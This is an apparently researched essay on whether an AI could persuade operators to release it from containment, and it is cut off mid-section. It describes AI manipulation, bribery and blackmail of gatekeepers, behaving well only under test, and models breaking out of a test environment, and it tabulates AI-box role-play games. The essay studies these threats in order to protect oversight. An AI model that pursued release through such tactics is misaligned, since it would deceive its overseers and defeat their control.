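# Could a persuasive AI recruit people to release it, and how can its operators and their successors be protected?

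## What an AI would need from a human accomplice

AI containment means the technical and organisational restrictions that keep an AI system from acting, or copying itself, beyond what its developer has authorised. They may limit which networks and files the system can reach, which commands it can run without a person's approval, and who can talk to it. People can lift these restrictions, so an AI does not have to break through them if it can persuade someone to remove them. Researchers discussed this possibility for years as a thought experiment. It has become more concrete with large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and can converse, write code and operate other software.

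Release here means any human act that removes or loosens containment, from granting a single permission to handing over a copy of the model. An operator is anyone who works with a contained AI or has a say in what it may do, including managers and executives who never interact with it. A successor is anyone who later takes over an operator's post or authority, such as a new owner, board member or official. An accomplice is anyone who helps the AI towards release, knowingly or not.

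### Why a developer restricts its own model

A language model's behaviour comes from training, not line-by-line programming, and its developer learns what the training produced mostly by testing. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) warned that testing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level ability, could itself be dangerous. A capable enough system could use a test to tamper with the test environment, copy itself to other computers, or convince its developers to do something dangerous. The tests that would show whether testing is safe may therefore be unsafe themselves. To address this, they proposed containment, which should stop the system from tampering with its surroundings and keep the researchers' observations trustworthy, so that the system can't falsify the log of what it did.

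In 2016 that was speculation about machines that didn't exist. Developers now give much the same reason for restricting models they sell. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has published a constitution describing how they should behave. In it, the company warns that training may have left current models with mistaken beliefs or flawed values, possibly without their being aware of it, and that humans need enough oversight to notice and correct this.

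That reasoning doesn't require the AI to be hostile. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that in July 2026, models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, hacked their way out of a test environment and attacked another company. A security expert quoted in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) described this as cheating on the assigned test rather than running amok. Human help is therefore only one way out, but no software fix can rule it out as long as somebody has the authority to change the restrictions.

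Developers could contain their models much more tightly. Babcock and colleagues pointed out that an AI limited to a small number of multiple-choice answers could hardly talk its way out, though it would be far less useful and much harder to study. They thought that past some level of intelligence an untrusted system should not hold two-way conversations at all, and that at a still higher level staff should handle even its log files with great care. Today, however, people use models mainly for conversation.

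### The acts that loosen containment

The smallest thing an accomplice could do is grant access, such as a password, a network connection, or standing permission to run commands without asking each time. Staff make such decisions routinely and usually for ordinary reasons, since a model that waits for approval gets less done. A manager can withdraw a permission later but can't undo what the AI has already done with it. If an accomplice copies the model, however, nobody can recall the copy. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called its weights, and anyone with the file and suitable computers can run it.

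A person can also help the AI by doing nothing. When a monitoring system flags odd behaviour, a reviewer can weaken containment by dismissing the flag as a false alarm. To an outsider, this looks just like an honest mistake, because dismissing false alarms is part of the reviewer's job.

An accomplice could also influence the decisions that organisations take collectively. OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group of company leaders who recommend what safeguards a model needs, and its policy is to hold back any model above a "High" capability threshold until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". Somebody has to judge what counts as sufficient, and an accomplice in that role could judge generously without breaking any rule. A person with no inside access can still campaign to change the rules by lobbying a legislature or pressing shareholders. This is slow, but if it works, it can lawfully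 lift restrictions from many systems at once.

What an accomplice could do for the AI depends largely on their position. Present staff have the necessary access, talk to the AI, and usually know why the restrictions exist. Their successors get the same authority but were not part of the discussions that produced the restrictions, and may see mainly the drawbacks. Outside activists have no authority and can only influence people who do, and most of them will have encountered the AI only as a product, never under test.

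Any of these people may help the AI without knowing it. Babcock and colleagues wrote of an AI that might "convince or trick" an operator. An operator who has been convinced is a witting accomplice, who knows that the act helps the AI towards release and does it anyway. An unwitting accomplice has been tricked, and approves a software change or passes on a file in the belief that it is routine. The AI has much less persuading to do in this second case, because the person needs no opinion about release and only has to believe something small and false about the task. Some cases are mixed, such as an engineer who knows that a shortcut breaks the rules but thinks its only effect is to save an afternoon's work.

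### Argument, manipulation, payment and threats

An AI could try to get somebody to perform such an act in four ways. The first two are rational persuasion and manipulation, as defined in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), a paper mainly by researchers at Google DeepMind. The paper uses "persuasion" for influence on a belief or action that a person could at least in theory resist, and divides it into these two kinds. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's own decision-making. Deception, the planting of false beliefs, is a special case of manipulation.

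Manipulation mostly relies on ordinary tactics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* begins with Irving, who has tried and failed to persuade Tonya with reasons. He might charm her, make her feel guilty, do her a small favour so that she feels obliged, or make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his. None of these tactics needs a body, and it is easy to imagine a helpful chatbot using them. Philosophers disagree about what the tactics have in common. Some define manipulation as bypassing reason, others as a form of trickery, and others as a form of pressure. The bypassing account has trouble explaining guilt trips and nagging, because the target is well aware of them.

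The philosopher Radim Belohrad holds that a manipulator always projects intentions that differ from the real ones. On his view, an AI that told an operator only the truth, while concealing that it was seeking its own release, would be manipulating the operator. By the definitions of El-Sayed and colleagues, the same conversation might count as rational persuasion, because the facts were relevant and the reasons sound. Belohrad's definition is more useful for containment, because an operator who is unaware of the AI's aim does not know what to check. Honest argument therefore means giving accurate reasons and disclosing the aim.

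El-Sayed and colleagues admit, however, that the distinction is hard to sustain in practice. A fitness coach, for example, may cite the proven health benefits of exercise and also shame the client about their body. They add that good reasons can lead to a bad result when a crucial fact is missing. Someone persuaded to give a child a nutritious meal may not know that the child is allergic to it. An operator who hears ten true reasons for a new network connection, but not the crucial fact against it, is in the same position.

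Payment works differently, since it can leave the person's beliefs unchanged. Someone who sells a copy of a model may think releasing it is a terrible idea. Instead of money, an AI could offer services such as writing software or solving research problems. Threats can also work without changing beliefs, by making the person afraid to refuse, for instance because a secret would be exposed. In 2024 El-Sayed and colleagues regarded coercion by AI as largely hypothetical and left it out of their study. Experiments on changing people's minds are useful for understanding argument and manipulation, but we can learn little from them about bribery or blackmail, which don't depend on changing beliefs. The history of people corrupting other people is more informative about those methods.

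Honest argument is the only one of the four that a developer may permit. Anthropic wants Claude to be free to express strong disagreement with its overseers through legitimate channels, but forbids it to deceive or manipulate them or to try to escape. It also forbids Claude to use bribery or exploit psychological weaknesses to convince people that something is true. But developers contain an AI because training may not have instilled the rules they wrote down.

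### How strong is "superhuman" persuasion?

People use the phrase to mean persuading better than an ordinary person, persuading better than experts in a given setting, or being able to get almost anyone to believe or do almost anything. These are claims of very different strength, and much of the disagreement about AI persuasion comes from switching between them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), an early company policy on catastrophic risks, distinguished several levels of persuasive ability. A "medium" model was about as persuasive as typical human material, such as an op-ed in a reputable paper or a conversation with a randomly assigned person. A "high" model was as effective as a "country-wide change agent". A "critical" model could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their natural interest, and OpenAI described only this level as a superhuman threat.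 OpenAI removed persuasion when it revised the framework, and said it would address the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

Researchers have measured the first two strengths in text conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in Britain discussed policy questions with either an AI or a human persuader. On a 0 to 100 scale of agreement, the AI systems moved opinion 8.2 percentage points further than ordinary online recruits and 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters. The participants were paid volunteers talking to a stranger, and they weren't told whether it was a human or an AI. The highest stake in any of the experiments was a £1 bonus that they could give to charity, and most of the change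 in opinion had faded when the researchers asked again months later. An operator knows that the other party is an AI, has a duty to refuse to release it, and may lose a job or worse by agreeing, but may also talk to it every day for a year.

Nobody has measured the third strength, and an ethics committee would be unlikely to approve the experiment needed to do so. The "high" step on OpenAI's scale is not established either, since a national figure has standing and a following that a debater in a chat window lacks. But an AI may not need anything like the third strength to get out, because release may take only one suitable person and one act.

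### Good reasons for letting an AI out

Some people will favour release after careful thought. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges uncertainty about whether Claude might have some kind of consciousness or moral status, and someone who takes that possibility seriously may conclude that confining the model wrongs it. Others will think of the benefits that restrictions prevent. Anthropic hopes its models will help to defeat diseases, says that an unhelpful answer is never automatically a safe one, and expects to give Claude more latitude as methods for checking its judgement improve. Anthropic therefore plans to loosen some restrictions, and an employee who argues for this at the right moment is doing their job properly.

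It is also no disgrace to be persuaded by an AI's arguments. Tom Stafford, a psychologist at the University of Sheffield quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*, regards the success of fact-based persuasion as good news for human reasonableness, because it ties what people will believe to what one can reasonably claim about the world. He is partly right, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that their participants were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and that both kinds were about equally associated with persuasion. Operators know more than survey volunteers about most of what a contained AI might tell them, but they may have little evidence of the AI's own aims except what it says.

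Someone's being persuaded to release an AI shows little about whether release is justified. It matters more whether that person could check the reasons against something other than the AI, and whether they had the authority to decide. Anthropic applies the second test to its own people. If a group inside the company bypasses the official processes for overseeing and deploying Claude, Claude should no longer treat that group's instructions as legitimate. Anthropic also tells Claude that it may find an argument for crossing one of its absolute limits interesting, and be unable to answer it immediately, and still decline to act. Similarly, an operator who thinks the AI is right can take the case to whoever has the authority to decide, and leave the restrictions in place until then.

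The evidence on whether operators would hold to that begins with the theoretical argument, followed by role-play experiments in which a person plays the confined AI, and then controlled experiments, first on opinions and then on actions. After these come the record of deployed models and of the people who have taken their side, and then cases in which people won over guards, officials and software maintainers. The measures for protecting operators and for keeping containment in force when they are replaced come last, because their worth depends on which of these dangers are real.

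## The theoretical argument that a better persuader would be let out

People feared that machines might take control before any machine could hold a conversation. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas, quotes the mathematician Alan Turing predicting in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control. Several writers contributed to the argument about persuasion, which came together roughly half a century later.

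I. J. Good, a British statistician who broke codes with Turing during the Second World War, expected intelligent machines to make useful political and economic suggestions. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he wrote that people would take these suggestions seriously if they were sensible and came from "impressive status-acquiring boxes". He also imagined an American and a Russian machine meeting at a summit conference and deciding to connect themselves into one. He didn't discuss how the two governments might react, but he welcomed the merger as a possible route to world government.

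In 1965 I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine better than people at every intellectual activity designs still better machines. In a passage reproduced in *Good 1964*, a flyingpenguin blog post on the paper, he wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Writers who quote the sentence often omit that condition, according to Gizmodo. Operators who learn from the machine how to control it are taking advice on containment from the system they are trying to contain.

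Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, wrote a short dialogue about whether an AI could persuade people to release it. One speaker wants to seal an AI in hardware that can communicate only with its programmers, who would keep it there until they were convinced it was safe. The other replies that this might hold a machine less intelligent than people, but that a much more intelligent one would convince them to open the box, adding that "humans are not secure." The first speaker can't see how talk alone could make people act against their will, and the other answers, "It would make you want to let it out." Yudkowsky later played the AI in role-play games where he tried to talk volunteers into releasing him.

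In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers considered keeping an AI in a simulated world from which nothing could leak. He concluded that this was impossible or at least pointless, because merely watching the AI lets information out, and an AI with no effect on people is no use to them. He was sure that a system far more intelligent than humans would get out if it wanted to and could communicate with people, because it could work out from human psychology which messages would get it access. He was more hopeful about earlier systems, only somewhat more intelligent than people, and thought it reasonable to study those under restrictions for a time.

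Two years later, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined "oracle" AIs, which only answer questions. They treated social engineering (the security term for getting into a system by deceiving or winning over the people who run it) as a way for an oracle to get out. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) then listed "social manipulation" among the abilities that would matter most to an AI seeking power. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of that chapter, he counted an ability as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeded the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. But his own scenarios need much less. He thought one pliable accomplice would probably be enough, and observed that people every day talk gullible strangers on the internet into following simple instructions.

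These writers share an argument with five premises:

1. The AI wants release.
2. It can communicate with people.
3. Some of the people it can reach are able to release it.
4. It understands them better than they understand it.
5. It can try again when an attempt fails.

The conclusion that somebody will eventually release the AI follows only if the AI could write a message that would persuade at least one of its operators or their successors. An AI might understand an operator perfectly and learn from this that nothing it could type would persuade them. Most of the disagreement is about whether the AI could write such a message.

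### Why an AI would want to get out

An AI can act as if it wants release without feeling anything. Good remarked in 1962 that a homing missile behaves as if it had a motive, and the argument requires no more than that. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, give the standard reason to expect such behaviour. More resources help with nearly any goal, and a system can't pursue its goal once it is switched off. So even an AI with a harmless assignment would have a reason to protect itself and acquire resources, and containment hinders both. Greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily change this. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a step-by-step reconstruction of the book's argument, includes his thesis that a system's cognitive abilities are largely independent of its final goals.

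The argument applies to systems that pursue goals and try to do so efficiently, as Sotala and Yampolskiy themselves state. *Artificial Intelligence*, a philosophical review of the case for catastrophic risk by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, likewise describes the argument as holding "under certain assumptions". A language model that answers one question and stops may not meet these assumptions. One that works for days towards an objective comes closer. It could try to escape without having a survival instinct, because the restriction may keep it from finishing its task, as apparently happened in the OpenAI breakout of July 2026.

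Developers can also try to train a model to accept its containment. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), Kaj Sotala, a researcher on AI risk, thought it might be possible to combine such a motive with external safeguards. The first premise may therefore hold for some models but not others.

### Contact and authority

In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the AI can talk only to its programmers. The online essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* says the leading companies' models can now reach almost a billion people through chat. But hardly any of those people can release an AI, and the model on sale isn't necessarily the one that most needs containing. A developer decides who talks to an unreleased model under test and can keep that number small, but at least one person has to talk to the model if anyone is to learn anything from it.

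Somebody in nearly every organisation can change the AI's restrictions. Chalmers expected this, because many of the benefits of advanced AI would come from giving it more access, so its makers would want a way to do that. Whether one person can act alone matters more. If a release takes three signatures, the AI has to persuade three people, or one person the other two defer to.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* says the heads of AI companies are the obvious targets. It argues that the industry selects leaders who expect AI to turn out well, and that these leaders, like everyone else, are biased towards things they helped to create. This is a guess about their character, but even if it is wrong, a chief executive can often overrule the people whose job is to say no, so rules that bind only junior staff leave the third premise intact.

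### Knowing the other side, and trying again

Chalmers recommended keeping information about people away from a contained AI, because it could model human psychology from human texts alone. Developers have done the opposite by training their models on such texts.

An AI could know a lot about people in general without knowing how to persuade a particular operator. The forum contributor trevor1 suggests that some combination of roughly 50 to 200 words would convince more than 30% of people that the welfare of wild animals is really important, and that a superintelligence could find it. Even if that is right, a message that persuades a third of the public may not persuade either of the two people who can release the AI. The AI would have to predict how those two would react, and it may know little about them beyond what they type.

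Commenters on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* disagreed about how much predicting people would help an AI persuade them. One thought that an AI able to simulate a person accurately could test arguments on the simulation and use whichever worked. Another doubted that persuasion depends mainly on arguments. Charles Manson controlled his followers through drugs and power games, and Daryl Davis seemed to get people to leave the Ku Klux Klan partly by making their beliefs hard to reconcile with their experience of him. An AI limited to chat couldn't give people drugs, but it could build a long acquaintance with them.

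Operators can read the AI's logs, reset it, and run the same conversation a thousand times with small changes, while the AI can do none of this to them. These advantages might make up for a difference in intelligence, depending on how much operators learn from these repeated tests. The results would be misleading if the AI behaved well only when it suspected it was being tested.

Repeated attempts favour the AI as long as failure has no consequences for it. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* notes that Lenin failed for years before war gave him his opportunity. An AI could be just as patient, and even a small chance of success adds up over enough attempts and enough operators. But a failed attempt may be the last, because an operator who recognises it can report it, and the developer can then retrain the model, restrict it further or shut it down. Prisoners have years to try to persuade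 their guards, and most of them stay in prison. Repetition is most dangerous when nobody can tell an attempt from ordinary helpful conversation. For example, an engineer has little to report if the AI says every week that one more permission would speed up the work.

### Offers to an altruist

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom argued that choosing altruistic operators, with no great interest in money or power, is no defence, because the AI can offer them an end to poverty or disease. Chalmers had earlier made a similar point, saying that the AI could talk about the people who would die in the coming days and months if it were not released. Such offers carry more weight with operators who care more about strangers. Unlike someone taking a bribe, these operators may also believe that accepting is right.

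The AI may really be able to provide the cure it offers, which makes it hard to train people to reject the offer. An operator can still ask why the cure requires release. Without leaving containment, an AI could design a drug and hand over the design for others to check. To get out, it would also have to argue that checking takes too long or that people would bungle the work. Those are partly claims about the operator's own institutions, which colleagues can assess better than the chemistry. An operator who is alone with the AI and thinking about people who are dying is badly placed to assess them.

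Armstrong and his co-authors proposed rules for questioning an AI, but said that designing institutions to withstand its social engineering was beyond the scope of their paper. This is a large omission, because if good character is no defence, choosing better people won't solve the problem and most of the protection has to come from the institution.

### People who would free it anyway

So far the argument has assumed that everyone in charge of an AI wants to keep it contained. Sotala doubted this. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, a summary of a 2018 book chapter, he listed five reasons why people might free one voluntarily:

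- profit or competitive pressure
- crime or terrorism
- ethical or philosophical conviction
- confidence that the AI is safe
- desperation

Sotala developed the argument from competition most fully. He argued in 2016 that a company whose rivals let AI run their business would have to do the same or lose, and would give its systems whatever freedom they needed to do the job. The danger of an expensive malfunction might hold back established firms, but start-ups could then overtake them by taking the risk. To show how much risk firms accept, he cited automated share trading, which continued after a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in 2012. He saw the same trend in weapons, where armed forces planned to move the human operator from approving each action to supervising the machine and stepping in if something went wrong.

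Ethical concerns could lead people to release the AI even if they think it can't suffer. Sotala suggested that a designer might come to see it as something like their child, and feel that it deserved to act for itself. Researchers might also release it because they are confident that it is too weak to be dangerous or that they have given it good values. They may be right. But an AI that wanted to encourage this belief would hardly need to argue for it, because the best evidence it could offer is behaving well for a long time, and a trustworthy AI would behave the same way.

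Sotala drew on the economist James Miller to argue that desperate people, such as those close to death or on the losing side of a war, might free even a dangerous AI. This would be rational if they valued their own survival above all and saw no better chance of it. Rasputin is a partial historical parallel. He owed much of his influence over the last Russian emperor and empress to their belief that he could heal their haemophiliac son. Criminals are the simplest case, since they would need access to the AI but no persuading.

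An AI doesn't need extraordinary persuasive ability in any of these cases. A person who already has a reason to release it may need only a nudge or an opportunity. Sotala's list is therefore a reason to think that release is more likely, but also that it depends less on superhuman persuasion. A company that protected its staff perfectly from manipulation could still release its AI because a competitor had just released one.

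Sotala added a case in which the AI stays formally contained but is effectively in control. It only gives advice, but the advice has never been wrong, and nobody wants to risk their job by going against it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had earlier observed that officials often follow procedure strictly because it protects them from blame, and Sotala thought that following an AI's recommendations could protect them even better. Good had described roughly this arrangement in 1962, as something to look forward to. Managers would find the AI's control hard to detect, since nobody would have lifted a restriction and the permission records would look normal.

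### Is there a ceiling on persuasion?

Sceptics mainly doubt that any message could move a determined operator. A brilliant chess player who starts with half the pieces can lose to a mediocre one, and an AI limited to text may be at a similar disadvantage, since it has no face, no money in hand and no social standing to share. The economist Bryan Caplan is confident that no intelligence in the universe could find ten words that would make him kill himself. Even hypnosis seems to work mainly on willing people.

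Ernest Davis, a computer scientist quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, objects more generally to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom had compared a superintelligent machine and people to a person and a mouse. Davis asks what would follow if they were more like an elephant and a mouse.

These are good objections to the idea of an AI that could make anyone do anything, but they are weaker against the idea of an AI that persuades an operator to release it. Caplan's example pairs a very short message with about the most extreme act there is, while an operator may talk to an AI for months, and releasing it may take only a single approval. AIs also often communicate through more than text. Bostrom suggested a text-only terminal because it would exclude emotive sounds and images, but current systems can generate images, video and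 speech, as a commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* points out. A developer who wants that protection therefore has to restrict the system to text.

An AI might also use bribery or blackmail instead of argument. *my brush with superhuman persuasion*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the claim that these are the most effective forms of persuasion. On that view, an AI that could discover people's secrets and desires would become vastly superhuman at persuasion without getting any better with words. But according to the same passage, the target has to believe the persuader will deliver what it offers. A contained AI can provide in advance only what it can deliver from inside. Once it is out, nobody can hold it to the bargain, and a moderately careful accomplice would realise this.

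Evolution provides a different reason to expect a ceiling. Another commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggested that the ability to persuade others has long affected who had children, so human minds are heavily optimised for it in a way they aren't for mathematics. AI might then surpass people at mathematics and programming long before it surpassed them at persuasion. The commenter had doubts, because language models could already write good oral arguments for the US Supreme Court and persuasive comments on r/changemyview, a forum where people ask others to challenge their opinions. Other readers replied that both settings reward orderly reasoning, and that Manson's hold on his followers depended on something else.

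The evolutionary objection has already failed for reasoned argument, since the AI systems that Hackenburg and colleagues tested were more persuasive than elite debaters. It may still hold for persuasion through loyalty, fear and obedience, which are more likely to decide whether an operator breaks a rule. Evolution presumably also improved people's resistance to persuasion, but only by other humans, and nobody knows how well that resistance works against a machine.

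The last objection is that societies adapt. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* begins with the view of its author's friend that there is "mostly an efficient market for power". On this view, a computer can be hacked suddenly, but people notice when someone is gaining influence over them in a new way, and resist. The essay replies that an AI need only match the most effective leaders in history, such as Lenin, Hitler or Napoleon Bonaparte, and that it can do so through human proxies whom it helps to power. If luck decides which proxies succeed, the AI can back many and then put more effort into those who make progress. Explicit ambition on that scale is rare in the population but much less rare among dictators, which the essay takes as evidence that they weren't merely lucky.

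That inference is weak, because it suggests that ambition helps but gives no idea of the odds, and even by the essay's account most people with such ambitions fail. To manage a collection of would-be Lenins, an AI would also need the freedom to talk to many people over years, remember what it had told them and direct help to the promising ones. An AI in wide use might have that freedom, but one in strict containment would not, so the more relevant threat there is the essay's shorter route of winning over the head of one AI company. Society can't push back against a private conversation it doesn't know about. Russian nobles eventually murdered Rasputin, but by then he had been influential for years.

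Another comment under the essay describes how an AI could be released without anyone masterminding it. A likeable AI attracts several talented people, who come to trust one another through it and start doing difficult things on its behalf. The commenter admitted that the engineers and security experts who would be most useful to the AI seemed surprisingly resistant to becoming attached to a chatbot. Although this was an impression and not a survey finding, it points to a weakness in the argument between the third and fourth premises, because few of the people who are easiest to persuade may be able to grant release.

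### What evidence would bear on each premise

The five premises and the added assumption that some message would work are all empirical. Theory alone can't establish that they hold for a given AI and a given staff, only that they are consistent with one another. A developer can check the second and third premises against its own access lists and approval rules, and can make them less true by changing those lists and rules. Checking the others requires tests of models or of people.

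| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI wants release | Models seek wider access in tests where nobody has told them to | Capable agents leave restrictions alone on long, difficult tasks |
| It can communicate with people | Many staff or customers talk to it freely | Few people do, through a narrow channel |
| Some of them can release it | One person has lifted restrictions alone | The system enforces several approvals, even for executives |
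| It understands them better than they understand it | It predicts how particular people will react, and they miss its attempts | Knowing the person adds little, and operators spot most attempts |
| It can try again | Failed attempts go unreported | Staff report attempts and the developer acts on the reports |
| Some message would work | People break a real duty after talking to an AI, or to a persuasive person | Trained operators refuse when the stakes are realistic |

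For the last row, one success proves that a working message exists, but any number of refusals proves only that those persuaders failed with those people. A later AI may be better than any of them. Yudkowsky's role-play games drew so much attention because a single win by a human playing the AI would cast doubt on the claim that talk could never be enough.

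## Role-play experiments in which a person plays the confined AI

The AI-box experiment is a text conversation between two people, one playing a confined AI and the other a gatekeeper who can let it out. Yudkowsky first played it in March 2002 and explained its purpose on a mailing list that July. He wanted to show that people who felt sure they could never be talked into releasing an AI, like the sceptic in a dialogue he wrote, were wrong.

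The game therefore tests people's confidence that they could always say no. It can't measure how often real operators would give in, and Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

### The rules

The first two games had only two fixed rules, a two-hour minimum and secrecy. Yudkowsky then wrote a fuller protocol, which later players have used or adapted. The players talk in a private chat channel. If the gatekeeper holds out, the AI player pays a small sum ($10 in the first game and $20 in the second). The AI player can promise or threaten anything within the story but can't offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper must release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. The AI player doesn't win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words, or by getting the gatekeeper to accept a blueprint or network connection that a real AI could use to escape.

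The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the time is up, but doesn't have to be reasonable. They can flatly refuse, use bad logic or drop out of character. However, the AI player controls most of the facts in the scenario. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say "here it is", and the gatekeeper can't reply that it failed in testing. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can say that the week has passed. A single gatekeeper has full authority to release the AI and can't consult any real person.

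Neither player may reveal what was said unless both agree. Yudkowsky didn't want people reading the transcript and deciding that they wouldn't have fallen for it. He also said he didn't want anyone else to know "the human root password". The secrecy stops readers from dismissing the result that way, but it also keeps outsiders from checking whether the gatekeeper gave in for a reason that would apply to a real AI.

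### Game by game

Yudkowsky won both games in 2002. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky (2008) recounts that people then began offering him thousands of dollars if he could get out. He checked that they could afford to lose the money and played three more games, winning the first and losing the next two, for a total of three releases in five games. He stopped because he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose. *AI-box experiment*, a wiki article hostile to Yudkowsky, points out that his own page about the experiment lists only the first two games.

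The next player to attract much attention was Tuxedage, a user of the forum LessWrong, who lost his first game as the AI in January 2013. That September, he reported one win in each role in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. As gatekeeper, he persuaded the other player to concede after 80 minutes. As the AI, he beat SoundLogic, who had won every previous game as gatekeeper and lost $40 on this one. Tuxedage had changed the rules so that the gatekeeper had to answer him and couldn't do anything else during the game. He had also spent hours studying SoundLogic's opinions and personality.

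Tuxedage then received many challenges and accepted the two highest bids to find out whether he had been skilful or lucky. He lost both games, as he reported later that month in *AI Box Experiment Update #3*. The first, against a forum user called Alexei, took two and a half hours, and the second, against an anonymous gatekeeper, took five. He won once more in October but published no full account. He puts his record at three wins and three losses, which apparently includes his win as gatekeeper. As the AI, he won two of his five games.

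In *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*, pinkgothic (2015) described winning as the AI and published the log, which winners almost never do. Pinkgothic and the gatekeeper regularly role-played together online, and pinkgothic expected to lose. The gatekeeper gave in after two hours and 32 minutes, two minutes past the limit they had agreed on, and then said he hadn't thought to check the clock.

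In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, Datawitch (2024) describes losing to a housemate called Ra. They played in separate rooms with no money at stake. The game lasted about four hours, although Datawitch could have stopped after two and won.

Players who lost as the AI have also written accounts. *gatekeeper victory ai box reflection* describes a loss in a game played without the usual $10 stake, which its writer thought unnecessary because players want to do well anyway. In *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating*, the AI player lost after two hours and 20 minutes to a gatekeeper who behaved like a bureaucracy, repeatedly checking with colleagues or explaining that a test was illegal. By then the gatekeeper had given the AI the medical databases of 500 hospitals and live video from people's phones, and had let it release nanobots into the atmosphere.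 Under the rules, the gatekeeper won, although in a real laboratory this would have been a catastrophic loss of containment.

| Date | AI player | Gatekeeper | Gatekeeper's stake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2002 | Yudkowsky | Nathan Russell | $10 | Released |
| July 2002 | Yudkowsky | David McFadzean | $20 | Released |
| By 2008 | Yudkowsky | Carl Shulman | Thousands of dollars | Released |
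| By 2008 | Yudkowsky | Russell Wallace | Thousands of dollars | Held |
| By 2008 | Yudkowsky | D. Alex | Thousands of dollars | Held |
| January 2013 | Tuxedage | MixedNuts | Not known | Held |
| September 2013 | Fjoelsvider | Tuxedage | Not known | Held |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | SoundLogic | $40 | Released |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | Alexei | $750 | Held |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | Anonymous | $750 | Held |
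| October 2013 | Tuxedage | DEA7TH | Not known | Released |
| 2015 | pinkgothic | Tarwedge | Not known | Released |
| 2024 | Ra | Datawitch | None | Released |
| Undated | A forum user | Anonymous | Not known | Held, after granting wide access |
| Undated | A forum user | Anonymous | None | Held |

The table lists seven releases in 15 games, but nobody knows how many games are missing, so it can't give a reliable success rate. Tuxedage wrote in 2013 that there had been a great many games and that the only AI wins he knew of were Yudkowsky's and his own. A reader replied by describing a series of games, only partly remembered, in which every gatekeeper but one had let the AI out. In the comments on Datawitch's account, at least two readers mentioned games they had won as gatekeeper, and one suspected that people don't bother to report such predictable results.

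### Why gatekeepers gave in or held out

The gatekeepers who gave in mostly describe becoming absorbed. Tarwedge had planned to run down the clock, and thought his mistake was discussing whether the AI should be out at all. He was moved by the argument that confining a thinking being is cruel. Datawitch had planned to refuse whatever the AI said, and finished the game exhausted. When asked, Datawitch said the same approach would work again, and would work faster.

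When a reader later asked SoundLogic whether he stood by the release, he said that after a fair bit of thought he didn't, and described what had happened as something like a "let the AI out of the box phase". With a real AI, it might have been too late by then. His answer suggests that some of these wins depended on the gatekeeper having to decide during the conversation.

Russell Wallace, one of those who held out, treated release as a serious question, but the wiki article quotes him as saying that "at no point was I on the verge of doing it". Alexei worried that the AI player could invent a backstory in which release was plainly right, such as one where the AI's makers had taken enormous care over safety, so he negotiated control over the facts of the story. He held out, though he came close to losing a couple of times and believed he would have lost under the original rules. His result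 fits the idea that an operator is much safer when the AI isn't the only source of information about itself, but this is only one game, and Alexei also had to leave as soon as the time was up.

The anonymous gatekeeper had read Tuxedage's earlier accounts, recognised some of his tactics and deceived him in return. He thought he might well have given in without that preparation.

Before playing, these gatekeepers were very sure they would win. Tuxedage recorded that Alexei gave him a 2% chance of winning and the anonymous gatekeeper gave him less than 1%. SoundLogic had said 1%, rising to 10% once he heard about earlier games, and Tarwedge had said 0%. Two of the four gave in and the other two reported close calls. Tuxedage was no better at forecasting. He put his own chances at 90% and 85% in the two games he lost. Alexei concluded that being unable to think of an argument that would persuade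 you is a terrible guide to whether one exists. The games can support this lesson even with so few players, because it concerns the gatekeepers' predictions and not how often AIs get out.

### How the game differs from real containment

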